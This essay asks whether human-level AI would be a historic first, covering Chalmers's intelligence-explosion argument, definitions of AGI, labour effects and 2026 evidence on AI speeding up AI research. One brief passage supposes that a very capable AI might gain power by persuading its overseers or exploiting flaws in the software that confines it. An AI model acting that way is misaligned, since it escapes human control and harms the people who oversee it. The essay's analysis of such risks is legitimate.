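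If human history begins with writing, Neanderthals don't count against AI being a first, since they died out about 40,000 years ago. But our species is around 300,000 years old, and for most of that time it shared the world with other humans. Neanderthals made glue from birch bark to fix stone points to wooden shafts, and our ancestors had children with them. We can't give them intelligence tests, so we don't know how close their intelligence came to ours. Still, our species seems to have been alone for only a small part of its existence. Human-level AI might end that period and also be the first such mind that anyone had made.

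### What "being" adds

People often talk about creating a being, which suggests more than a capable tool. They might mean that it would act on its own initiative or be conscious.

Most AI systems act only when someone gives them a task. Chen and colleagues argue that this doesn't stop them from being intelligent. They compare language models to the Oracle of Delphi, understood as giving accurate answers but only when asked. On Daily Nous, Will Conner objects that general intelligence plausibly requires forming new goals in new situations and pursuing them adaptively, and that Chen and colleagues hardly argue against this. The objection has some force, because people form new goals all day. If this counts as an intellectual ability, an oracle fails on breadth as well as separateness.

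But a system that waits for a request can still have goals. List's definition concerns what the system does once the work begins. An AI agent that repairs a program has information about the code, a target such as passing a set of tests, and the ability to change the files until it hits the target. The definition doesn't restrict where the goal comes from, so a person who acted only when asked would still be an agent.

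A developer can also easily remove the waiting by setting the harness to prompt the model every few minutes to decide what to do next. It would be strange if adding a timer turned a tool into a being, so initiative in this sense can't be very important. It is harder to say whether the resulting goals would really be the system's own.

The claim that building such a mind would change history doesn't depend on the mind being conscious. Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour alone, because systems with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious. Bostrom's 1998 definition also leaves open whether a superintelligence would be conscious. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, also writing on Daily Nous, objects that behaviour isn't enough even for intelligence. His example is an enormous table that lists a suitable reply to everything anyone could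 type. It would answer perfectly, but nobody would call it intelligent. Maudlin accepts that the table would have to be larger than the visible universe, but his point is about the concept of intelligence. I think he is right about the concept, but such a table, if somebody had one, would be just as useful as a real mind.

Consciousness does matter if the claim is that people would have created a new subject of experience, which could suffer or be wronged. Kuipers thinks companies are unlikely to be conscious in any meaningful sense, and few people think chess engines are. Requiring consciousness therefore makes it easier to argue that such a mind would be a first, but much harder to know whether one has been built, because there is no agreed test for consciousness in machines.

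Several versions of the claim that this would be a first are false, because minds have produced better minds before and people have made things that outperform them at particular kinds of work. But nobody before the age of AI had deliberately built an agent, other than a person or a group of people, that matched its makers across a broad range of tasks, using a method they could copy and improve. This is also true if the agent must be conscious.

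### Unprecedented does not mean unpredictable

Even if nothing like this has ever happened, its consequences might still be predictable, because some unprecedented events are. Before the first atomic explosion, in July 1945, the physicists who had built the bomb held a betting pool on its power. Their guesses ran from zero to the equivalent of 45,000 tons of TNT, and the actual figure was about 20,000. They had no precedent, but they did have a good theory. Stock markets, by contrast, provide new precedents every day, yet Danzig doubts that any subject has attracted so much effort at prediction with so little success.

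We have no comparable theory of what human-level AI would do to the world, but we do have some trends. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar grows by about 1.5 times a year, spending on hardware by about 2.5 times, and the efficiency of algorithms by about 3 times. Together, these increase effective computing power roughly tenfold a year, or by a factor of ten billion over a decade. If the true rate were fivefold, the factor would be only about ten million. Genewein and colleagues say it is harder to forecast what AI will be able to do with that computing power.

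The arrival of humans among the apes is a partial analogy. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2009) attributes our dominant position to our brains rather than our muscles or teeth. The publisher's description of his 2014 book adds that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and that ours could come to depend on machines in the same way. This is a reason to expect a much more intelligent party to have a great deal of power, but we can't infer from it how that party would use its power. Some humans, for example, have poached gorillas, while others have set up national parks.

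The analogy also breaks down in two ways. Gorillas had no part in making humans, whereas people would build the AI and so can act before it does. And our rise was slow, as we lived by hunting and gathering for more than nine-tenths of our time on Earth. Much of our power comes from knowledge built up over thousands of years, which AI systems can draw on from the start.

The Industrial Revolution is more recent and better documented. *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010) argues that it was the real singularity, with technology growing exponentially but in ways that even geniuses couldn't predict. In 1865, for example, the economist Stanley Jevons correctly saw that Britain's use of coal couldn't keep growing at the same rate, but he didn't expect oil to replace coal for many uses. *AI as Social Technology* describes AI as a further stage of the same revolution and argues that people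 can't predict its consequences but can study them as they happen.

Even the general direction might have been hard to predict. People became healthier on average in the industrial age. In the discussion after Hillis' talk, the psychologist Alison Gopnik pointed out that people might have expected the huge new organisations of that age to frustrate individuals' goals.

But the Industrial Revolution took more than a century, which gave people time to pass factory laws and form trade unions, and steam engines never designed better steam engines. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that AI could drive a century of technological progress in less than a decade. At that speed, studying the consequences as they happen would be much riskier. The paper recommends preparing for many different challenges at once while being ready to change our minds, even about fundamental things.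 That seems sensible, because not knowing what will happen gives us no reason to be confident that it will go well or badly.

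## What the milestone is supposed to mark

People who expect human-level AI to change history disagree about what the change will be. Some think machines will begin to design better machines. Others think machines will do most of the work people are now paid for, or that humans will stop being the most capable agents on Earth. Still others think the main change will be in how people see themselves and what they owe to other minds.

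A system could cause some of these changes without the others. A program that designed learning algorithms better than anyone, but couldn't run a shop or write a tactful letter, might start an intelligence explosion while putting few people out of work. A cheap and competent office assistant with no talent for research might put many people out of work without starting an intelligence explosion. Each reason therefore needs its own threshold, and "human level" may not be the right one for any of them.

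### Machines that design better machines

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion starts with an ultraintelligent machine, which he defines as one that surpasses people at every intellectual activity, including designing machines. It would therefore design better machines than people can, those machines would design better ones in turn, and people would fall far behind. The argument requires much less than this definition, because a machine that surpassed people only at designing machines could also take the first step.

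Chalmers rebuilt the argument in 2010 so that critics would have to say which part they rejected. His version has three premises:

1. Equivalence: there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average person.
2. Extension: if there is, AI more intelligent than the most intelligent person will soon follow.
3. Amplification: if that happens, AI far more intelligent than any person will soon follow.

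"Soon" here means within decades, but Chalmers allows centuries for the equivalence premise. He also assumes that no war, energy shortage, decision to stop or other obstacle prevents intelligent systems from using their ability to create others. In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years, though he thought it more likely than not by 2100.

Chalmers supports the equivalence premise by arguing that the brain is a machine and that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. For the extension premise, he relies on extendible methods. The amplification premise restates Good's argument as a chain, which starts with people building a system somewhat more intelligent than themselves. If that system's extra intelligence lets it build another that is more intelligent by the same proportion, and every later system can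 do the same, the chain will eventually reach superintelligence.

This works only if the steps keep their size. Chalmers calls this assumption the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, 20 generations will multiply intelligence by 1.1²⁰, or about 6.7. But if each gain is half the one before, the second generation adds 5%, the third 2.5% and so on. The total is then 1.10 × 1.05 × 1.025 × …, which never exceeds about 1.21 however many generations follow.

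The gains could also shrink more slowly, to a half, a third, then a quarter of the first gain, and so on. Intelligence would then have no upper limit, but a thousand generations would still multiply it by only about 2.1. So a critic needs to show only that improvements get harder to find at a moderate rate, not that intelligence has an upper limit.

The length of a generation matters too. Twenty generations take less than two years if each lasts a month, but a century if each lasts five years. Chalmers quotes a scenario that the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky published in 1996, in which human-level machines take over the design of computers. Their speed doubles after two years. The next doubling takes one year, because the designers now think twice as fast, and the one after that takes six months. At this rate, infinitely many doublings would fit into four years, though physical limits would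 end the process long before that. Chalmers points out that even if the proportionality thesis were false, a modest gain in intelligence combined with a large gain in speed would have some of the effects of an explosion.

Chalmers thinks diminishing returns may be the most serious obstacle of this kind. He replies that small differences in design ability seem to have large effects, since Turing could design a computer and an average person could design nothing of importance. This is good evidence that talent matters at a given moment in a field's history, but weaker evidence that each advance leaves the next one just as easy. In many fields, later advances are harder. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues estimated that keeping up the pace of improvement in computer chips took about 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s. AIs that do research might escape this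 problem for a while, because people could make more of them by copying.

Chalmers thought the most likely obstacle was that people or the machines themselves would choose not to go on. When he discussed this with cadets and staff at the US military academy at West Point, they mostly agreed that their government wouldn't try to prevent such AI, because that would only make a foreign power more likely to build it first.

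If self-improvement is what makes the milestone historic, the threshold concerns AI research, and the comparison is with human AI researchers. Chalmers notes that the process "need not start at the human level", since in principle a system far less intelligent than people overall could begin it if it could improve itself. Google DeepMind's safety rules include thresholds for AI research that a system could reach without being able to do anything else. Mantic's *When will a Google AI system achieve an "Autonomy level 1" Machine Learning R&D risk level?* quotes the 2025 version of the rules, which has one threshold for AI that substantially speeds up AI progress, for example to twice its 2020–2024 rate, and another for AI that can fully automate AI research at a competitive cost.

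### The work people are paid for

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is a natural definition for someone who expects AI to transform the economy, but AI could replace workers without meeting it. An employer can replace a bookkeeper with a machine that is no better than she is if it costs less than her salary. But a machine that was better than any bookkeeper might still not replace one if it made a disastrous mistake every month.

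Much paid work is also physical. A system could match people at every intellectual task and still be unable to unblock a drain or lift a patient out of bed. Reaching the threshold for these jobs depends on robots as well as intelligence.

Automating most of a job's tasks is different from replacing most of the people who do it. Suppose AI does nine-tenths of a translator's work, so that each translator can handle ten times as much text. If lower prices lead customers to want ten times as much translation, no translator has to lose her job. If they want only three times as much, seven out of ten translators will lose their jobs. The same advance in AI can cause mass unemployment in one trade and none in another, so tests of the AI alone can't predict job losses.

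### The most capable agents

Bostrom's comparison with gorillas, whose fate depends on a more intelligent species, gives a third reason to care. For this reason, some abilities matter more than others. A machine could write better poems than anyone without threatening our position, but one much better than us at planning, persuasion, breaking into computers and running organisations might well threaten it.

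AI could also be compared with organised groups of people rather than with individuals. People dominate gorillas because they organise themselves in large groups and share what they learn. One person alone in the forest with a gorilla wouldn't dominate it. A machine as capable as a single average adult would be equally weak against a state with an army and a million officials. To displace humans, a system would have to outdo organised groups of people. But if its owners could run a million cooperating copies, each copy might not need to be superhuman.

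The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea that AI will reach a critical point beyond which people can't control it. In a May 2025 essay for their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, they distinguish capability, the capacity to solve tasks correctly, from power, the ability to change the environment. A system's power depends on what people connect it to and allow it to do. They argue that people can keep AI under oversight however capable it becomes, because companies have strong business reasons to do so and regulation can strengthen those reasons.

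Capability is distinct from power, since a chess grandmaster in a locked cell has plenty of capability and very little power. But capability makes power harder to withhold. Many people would have to choose to withhold it at the same time. A company that lets its AI agents spend money and sign contracts without approval may overtake a competitor that doesn't, and each new permission may look harmless by itself. A very capable system might also gain power that nobody meant to give it, by persuading its overseers or exploiting a flaw in the software that confines it.

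### Self-image and duties

Sigmund Freud wrote in 1917 that science had wounded human pride three times. Copernicus had shown that the Earth isn't the centre of the universe, Darwin had shown that people are animals, and Freud believed he had shown that we aren't in charge of our own minds. Machines as intelligent as people could be a fourth wound.

This kind of change doesn't happen at any fixed level of ability. The Go champion Lee Sedol retired in 2019, three years after losing to AlphaGo, saying that even if he became the best player in the world, there was an entity he could not defeat. AlphaGo could only play Go. Kasparov lost a chess match to a computer in 1997, but millions of people still play chess and now study it with much stronger programs. Chalmers mentions the worry that an intelligence explosion would make some intellectual work seem pointless. The examples suggest that the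 effect depends on what people want from the work. A mathematician who wants to be the first to prove a theorem has more to lose than one who wants to understand it.

Duties to other minds depend on whether those minds have experiences or interests, not on how intelligent they are. People owe care to babies and dogs because babies and dogs can suffer. People might owe something to an AI system that could suffer, even if it were much less intelligent than a dog, and nothing to a superintelligence that had no experiences or interests of its own. No score on a test of ability could therefore show that a system had reached the point at which people owe it something.

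### Whether it is a milestone at all

The human level of intelligence matters wherever machines compete with people, even if it is, as Goertzel has remarked, an arbitrary point. He is probably right as far as the theory of intelligence goes, because nothing suggests that machines must work differently just above that level. Similarly, 25 kilometres an hour has no special place in physics, but a dog running at that speed can catch a person who runs at 24. The human level is different in each kind of competition because the people are different.

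Narayanan and Kapoor go further and argue that AGI isn't a milestone on any definition. They contrast it with the atomic bomb. Nobody could doubt that the bomb had exploded, and it affected the world at once. They argue that people could doubt whether AGI had been reached, and that reaching it would not have immediate effects.

Their main argument is that adoption is slow. Before a technology changes the economy, companies have to turn it into useful products, train their staff and reorganise their work, and governments have to change laws. This took decades with electricity and computers. Even the Industrial Revolution produced average growth of less than 3% a year, and was remarkable because that growth lasted so long. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI's effects to arrive over decades, however capable laboratories make it. They also argue that as AI makes some tasks cheap, people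 will move to tasks it can't yet do.

If AGI means AI that outperforms people at most valuable work, its arrival depends on the world as much as on the AI. For example, a system can't do a medical researcher's job unless people let it run experiments on patients, and Narayanan and Kapoor think they shouldn't. People can apply this definition only in hindsight. If AGI means AI that passes certain tests, a system might qualify and still have little practical use. Either way, Narayanan and Kapoor conclude, a company's declaration that it has built AGI gives businesses and governments nothing to act on.

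An event can be historic without being obvious at the time, which answers part of this case. The Industrial Revolution, for example, has no agreed starting date. But knowing this doesn't help anyone who has to decide what to do, so the argument about adoption matters more.

The best reply is that AI could help with its own adoption. A sufficiently capable AI could rewrite a company's software, train its staff and draft its new procedures, whereas an electric motor couldn't redesign a factory to make good use of electric motors. If the AI could use email and ordinary office programs as a new employee does, the company might not need to reorganise much. Narayanan and Kapoor are extremely sceptical of such "drop-in replacements". Changing laws, doing building work and earning trust would also still take time. But earlier technologies are weak evidence that adoption must take decades, because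 none of them could do this kind of work.

They also concede that if AI could greatly accelerate AI research, its effects might be sudden in some respects, so early warning systems for this are important. They add that definitions of AGI don't capture this kind of self-improvement, since AGI might arrive long before it or long after. A threshold can therefore give people something to act on if it measures the particular change they are worried about. A laboratory that finds its research running at twice the old rate has a reason to tighten its security, whether or not anyone calls its models AGI. Their argument is therefore much stronger against a single milestone for every purpose than against separate milestones for separate purposes.

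Even very rapid growth in intelligence wouldn't guarantee a break in history. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad treats accelerating growth and a resulting break in human history as separate parts of the hypothesis. By late 2026 there was some evidence about both.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant overall acceleration of its AI research, according to the Russian technology site iXBT (*Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения*, 2026). The assessment drew on a survey of 12 senior staff. AI wrote more than 75% of the company's production code, but about 88% of changes still needed human edits. Gemini's score on an internal index of 92 tests had risen by 0.118 points a month since April, about 30% faster than the earlier 0.091, but the difference was too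 small to rule out chance. According to FutureSearch (2026), the official description of Gemini 4 Argon, the model DeepMind had just released, lists neither of the company's two thresholds for AI research as reached.

At the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of DeepMind, gave a different impression, telling the Financial Times that advances in self-improvement were behind the company's faster development and better models, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026). Mint's account contains no measurement of the effect. Both statements might be true, since DeepMind had released several newer models since the October report, and a real speed-up of 30% could easily have failed to reach statistical significance. But the October report is based on measurements, and a company competing for customers has an obvious reason to advertise this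 kind of progress.

An earlier Google result shows how AI can make a real contribution without speeding up the whole process much. Playtech.ro's *Google DeepMind spune că AI începe să accelereze dezvoltarea altor AI* reports that AlphaEvolve, a Google system that searches for better algorithms, made one routine used in training Gemini 23% faster, but total training time fell by only about 1%. The routine must have accounted for roughly 5% of the total, so even eliminating it would have saved only that much. Similarly, if AI did four-fifths of research work instantly and left the rest unchanged, research would go only five times as fast.

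OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) shows how unevenly AI helps with research. In October, its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, up from 23% in March. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% at writing the code that runs finished models. According to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's staff said the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor were still mostly human, although one specialist credited an agent with suggesting important ideas.

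If agents take over the routine work, choosing and interpreting experiments will make up more of the work that remains. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models do this on eight new AI research tasks, such as choosing training data for a language model. The model under test decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. A separate AI agent, the same in every run, wrote the code so that the tested model's programming skill would not affect the result. Each attempt was limited to 40 hours on one powerful chip and 120 hours overall.

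Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, some from leading AI companies, who worked with the same coding agent and limits. At least two attempted each task, and the best attempt served as the human baseline. If the expert needed 40 hours of computing to reach a score and the model needed 20, the model was twice as efficient.

The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as this baseline, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The leading models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, whereas before that it had doubled every 14 months.

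This is strong evidence that AI can do an important part of research better than many experts, but weaker evidence that an explosion is approaching. Relative to the experts, the quality of the models' final results doubled only about every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Every task came with a fast and reliable score, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the score on four tasks, the two models they tested became about half as efficient, although with so few tasks this could have been chance.

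None of the 540 classified model submissions contained a newly invented component. The humans didn't invent any either, so this may reflect the tasks as much as the models. Neither the models nor the humans had to choose which problem to work on.

Other studies suggest that models are weaker at these less structured parts of research. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of pairs. Guessing would give 50%, and another human researcher would agree on about 77%. The test measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong about which research will succeed.

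In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor, Narayanan and their colleagues describe a more open-ended test. They gave agents the main questions of two unpublished AI papers, thousands of dollars and six days. The researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. The agents had dropped promising ideas on the basis of poor data and spent less than half of their budget for AI use. Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them, but the reviewers also knew the research questions unusually well.

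Jaffe and Sherburn's results can also be added to a numerical version of the proportionality thesis. Tom Cunningham and colleagues calculated that, for progress to sustain itself, AI must raise effective research effort by about 17% for each one-point rise in a general index of AI ability. They estimated that it actually adds about 9%, but they left out the gain from better choice of experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn found that this gain makes computing power for experiments about 16% more effective for each point. Including it would make progress self-sustaining under most of Cunningham and colleagues' estimates, but only if AI directed every experiment and no research money went to people. If a third of the money still paid human researchers, progress would be self-sustaining under about half of the estimates at best, and under none if experiments took up more than about 30% of spending.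 The case for an explosion therefore depends heavily on how nearly complete the automation is, and in late 2026 it was far from complete.

### Are companies producing more with AI?

The labour argument is about what happens when people use AI at work. Software companies were among the earliest to adopt AI agents, and UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* reports on a Harvard study of more than 700 of them. After introducing agents, the companies produced 30% more code, but the study detected no increase in the number of planned features they completed. New code took 49% longer to get through review, and reviewers asked for changes nearly twice as often. People still did most of the reviewing, so the extra code piled up waiting for review.

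Narayanan and Kapoor predicted this kind of bottleneck. But the data end in March 2026, before the release of the strongest current models, and AI is starting to review code as well as write it. The lack of extra finished features also fits the view that AI will transform the economy only once it can do whole jobs without much human help.

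## Choosing a definition of human-level and superhuman AI

People often use "AGI" for very different thresholds. Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind use it for a system about as good as the median person at most cognitive (mental rather than physical) tasks. Marcus (2026), in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, quotes Hassabis, the company's co-founder, as reserving the word for a system with all the cognitive abilities people have, "and I mean all". These include Einstein's ability to find a new theory of physics and Picasso's ability to start a new kind of art. Nobody who ever lived would meet Hassabis's definition, though plenty of ordinary people would meet the first. According to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*, the company defines AGI as a system with the cognitive capabilities of the human brain, which could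 mean either.

### Almost all cognitive tasks

METR's *AGI*, a briefing from a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gives the common definition of AGI as AI that would match or exceed people at the vast majority of cognitive tasks. This kind of definition suits someone tracking AI's overall progress, because it isn't tied to a single occupation or danger. But it leaves out cost and speed. Burnell and colleagues point out, for example, that a self-driving car has to notice a hazard quickly as well as correctly.

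Judging whether a system can do the "vast majority" of tasks requires counting tasks, and there is no natural way to count them. Writing emails could be one task or forty, with separate tasks for apologies, invoices and so on. If a list had forty writing tasks and two planning tasks, a system that wrote well but couldn't plan at all would pass 95% of them.

Burnell and colleagues avoid this by dividing the mind into faculties instead of listing tasks. They name ten: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving and social cognition. They argue that a system below the human median in even one of these will probably struggle with some real work. Dan Hendrycks and his colleagues also propose a definition with ten abilities.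 Such lists make it harder to hide a weakness among many similar strengths, although psychologists could reasonably divide the mind in other ways.

Showing that a system fails this kind of definition is much easier than showing that it meets one. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, reviewed nine definitions, including Turing's imitation game, and noted that a single task that people can typically do and the system can't is enough to rule the system out. Nobody can test every task, so they suggest that testers keep adding new ones. Eventually, any remaining failures would be too specialised to matter in practice.

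*Human ≠ AGI* (2020) raises a different problem by treating "general" and "human-level" as separate thresholds. It defines an agent as general if it can learn anything that any other agent can learn. People aren't general in this sense, since no person could learn to memorise a million random digits at a glance, as a computer can. A system that could learn everything people can learn, but nothing more, would be human-level without being general. This is a fair criticism of the name AGI, but anyone who wants to know whether machines have caught up with people can ask about human-level AI instead.

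The psychologist Alison Gopnik goes further in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* and denies that general intelligence exists, whether artificial or natural. She argues that abilities can conflict, as in young children, who learn fast but plan badly. Even if she is right, a definition by tasks can still work, because a system might match people at everything by having a thousand unrelated skills.

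### Whether physical work counts

Early definitions assumed that a human-level machine could do physical work. Scientific American reports that in 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted machines that would "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke, have a fight". A later proposal, often credited to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, would have a machine enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told the magazine that people dropped physical tasks from common definitions once it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and then of whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection.

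Morris and colleagues say that physical abilities make a system more general but aren't necessary for AGI, and they mention that these abilities seem to lag behind the others. This looks a bit like adjusting the definition to fit what AI can already do. The lag is a reason to expect systems to fail a physical test, but not a reason to drop the test.

A better reason is that someone paralysed from the neck down can be as intelligent as anyone else. But this shows only that intelligence doesn't require a working body. Using a body well also takes perception, timing and planning, and Burnell and colleagues include motor movements in the faculty they call generation. Hassabis also includes physical intelligence in his definition, with elite athletes as his example.

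A remote-controlled robot could separate the two questions. If a person watching through the robot's cameras can use its arms to load a dishwasher, the robot's body is good enough for the job. If an AI system with the same cameras and arms breaks the plates, it lacks an ability that the person has, and it seems arbitrary not to call that ability mental. So a definition of human-level intelligence should probably include controlling a body but not having one. Someone mainly worried about machines that design better machines can leave out most physical work, but someone worried about employment needs to include all of it.

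### Paid work

OpenAI's charter sets the threshold at outperforming people at "most economically valuable work". Morris and colleagues like that performance under this definition can be measured in money and that the definition doesn't depend on how the system works inside. But it leaves out abilities that people value without buying them, such as a parent's skill at comforting a frightened child. It is also unclear whether the definition covers physical work. Morris and colleagues suspect that OpenAI didn't mean to include it, because the company closed its robotics team in 2021.

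The value of work also changes when machines can do it. Suppose AI could do 60% of all paid work by value, and competition between AI companies cut the price of that work by 90%. If customers bought no more of it than before, its share of the total value would fall to 6 parts in 46, or about 13%. A system could therefore meet the charter's definition at release and fail it a few years later because the work it does had become cheaper. To prevent this, the definition needs to use the value of each kind of work in a fixed year, such as 2018, when OpenAI published the charter.

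METR uses a stricter version, in which AI automates the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level, including complex projects that last for months. Including these projects rules out a system that does each hour's work well but loses track of the project as a whole.

The AI researcher Nils Nilsson proposed an employment test, which is based on whether machines can do whole jobs. The test is much harder to pass than it sounds, because a machine that fails at one essential task can't do the job alone. Suppose machines can do 90% of tasks, and each job consists of 20 tasks drawn at random. The chance that machines can do all 20 is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If they can do 99% of tasks, the chance rises to about 82%. Real jobs aren't random collections of tasks, but machines will still be able to do a smaller share of jobs than of tasks whenever the difficult tasks are spread over many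 jobs.

When Katja Grace and her colleagues surveyed AI researchers, forecasts of when machines could do "all occupations" were decades later than forecasts for "all tasks". The dates should match, because a job is made of tasks, so a machine that can do all tasks can do all jobs. Perhaps "occupation" made the researchers think of licences, trust and responsibility, or of particular people such as surgeons and judges. AI has since advanced too fast for the dates to be of more than historical interest, but the gap shows that even experts can give very different answers to questions that seem equivalent. A forecast of human-level AI is therefore hard to interpret without the exact wording of the question.

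### DeepMind's grid

Morris and colleagues tried to make room for several definitions at once. Their grid of performance and breadth has five levels above "No AI":

- Emerging: equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better.
- Competent: at least as good as the 50th percentile of skilled adults.
- Expert: at least the 90th percentile.
- Exceptional: at least the 99th percentile.
- Superhuman: better than everyone.

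"Skilled adults" are people who already have the skill, so the grid compares a system's Japanese only with that of Japanese speakers. This makes the levels harder to reach than they would be if the percentiles covered everyone. Fewer than one person in fifty speaks Japanese, so a system at the 50th percentile of Japanese speakers is better at Japanese than about 99% of people.

A general system's level is the highest one it reaches on most cognitive tasks, although it may be much better at some. The tasks must include metacognitive ones, such as learning a new skill and knowing when to ask for help. The system only has to be able to do the tasks, so a law that kept it out of hospitals wouldn't lower its level. Morris and colleagues argue that including actual use in the definition would confuse what a system can do with what society lets it do.

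The grid shows how two people might agree completely about what a system can do and disagree only about which level counts as AGI. In 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that the leading language models were already AGI because they could attempt such a wide range of tasks. Morris and colleagues place this claim at the Emerging level, the usual definition of AGI as matching typical people at Competent, and the definition in OpenAI's charter closest to Exceptional.

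But the grid can't yet be used to decide close cases, because Morris and colleagues don't list the tasks and decline to say what share of them a system must pass. They expect the share to be very high but below 100%, since people can't do everything either.

### Learning new skills

All of these definitions measure what a system can do now. The AI researcher François Chollet instead defines intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills. On this view, skill alone doesn't show much intelligence, because a developer can produce it by giving a system enough practice. AlphaGo Zero practiced on 4.9 million games of Go, while a person who played ten games a day for forty years would play 146,000. AlphaGo Zero became a far better player than any human but learned much less from each game.

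To apply the definition, testers need tasks that are new to both people and machines, and a count of how many attempts each requires. A fair comparison should also allow for earlier experience. For example, an adult who learns a card game in one evening has played other games for years, and a language model was trained on the rules of thousands of games.

This definition helps predict how a system will cope with the unexpected. It also identifies a weakness of current systems. According to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026), Hassabis listed continuous learning among the problems still to solve, since models don't automatically update their underlying knowledge when they encounter something new.

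Chollet's definition leaves out copying, which lets machines make up for slow learning. If a model needs 10,000 examples to master a new tax form, and a million copies then use what it has learned, that works out to one example for every hundred copies. An employer would probably be satisfied with that, even if the model ranked below a trainee under Chollet's definition.

### A formula for intelligence

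Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted a measure that didn't depend on human tasks at all. They began with an informal definition of intelligence, an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned it into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π)

- Υ(π), pronounced "upsilon of pi", is the intelligence of the agent π.
- μ is an environment, which takes in the agent's actions and sends back observations and rewards. It can be any game, puzzle or world that a computer could simulate, including one with chance events.
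- V(μ, π) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Σ means that we add up the results for all environments.

Suppose there are only two environments, a simple game with a K of 2 and a complicated one with a K of 5. Their weights are 1/4 and 1/32. Anna's program has an expected reward of 0.9 in the simple game and 0 in the complicated one, so its score is 0.9 × 1/4 = 0.225. Ben's program has an expected reward of 0.5 in the simple game and a perfect 1 in the complicated one, so its score is 0.5 × 1/4 + 1 × 1/32, or about 0.156. Anna's program scores higher because the simple game has eight times the weight. Ben's would need an expected reward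 of 0.775 in the simple game to tie.

The real formula covers infinitely many environments, so it can't give them all equal weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Given the series 2, 4, 6, 8, most people would expect 10 to come next. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, but its fifth is 58. Intelligence tests count 10 as the right answer, so they already reward using Occam's razor.

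*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes connecting intelligence with good decisions in many environments, but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. Even someone who accepts the razor for making guesses might doubt that it should determine how much each environment counts. People care far more about medicine and politics than about coin games, no matter how many bits each takes to describe.

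The formula gives narrow systems sensible scores. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov at chess, would score very low because it could only play chess. A crude program that repeated whatever had earned rewards before would score higher because it would do fairly well in many environments.

Nobody can compute the score exactly, because no program can compute K for every string. Suppose such a program existed. Someone could then use it to write a program that went through all possible strings in order, computed K for each, and printed the first one with a K above a billion. This new program would be much shorter than a billion bits, but by the definition of K, no program that short can print that string. This is a contradiction, so a program that computes K can't exist. The same problem affects environments, because Legg and Hutter measure their complexity by encoding them as strings.

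K can be approximated from above. Someone who finds a 500-bit program for an environment knows that the environment's K is at most 500, and might later find a shorter program. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, describe the measure as only asymptotically computable and try to build a practical test from it. The estimates improve with more computing, but in general nobody can tell how close they are to the true value.

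K also depends on the programming language. Legg and Hutter show that switching languages changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, which they expect to be small for reasonable languages. But a ten-bit difference in K changes a weight about a thousandfold. If a different language gave the simple game a K of 5 and the complicated one a K of 2, Anna's program would score about 0.03 and Ben's about 0.27, reversing their ranking.

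The most serious problem with using this measure to judge human-level AI is that nobody knows how people would score. Legg and Hutter say that much of the human brain is specialised for processing sensory information, and they wonder whether some learning programs might score higher than people. Genewein and colleagues use the formula only to support the idea that intelligence lies on a continuum, and they describe human level in ordinary words.

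### Definitions by effect

Someone who cares about AI's consequences can choose a definition based on them. METR describes transformative AI as a concept that emphasises social change comparable to the Industrial Revolution. Other definitions of this kind use $100 billion in profits, a threshold relevant to contracts, or economic growth of 10% a year, a figure METR traces to Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft. At 10% a year the world economy would double about every seven years, compared with about 23 years at 3%.

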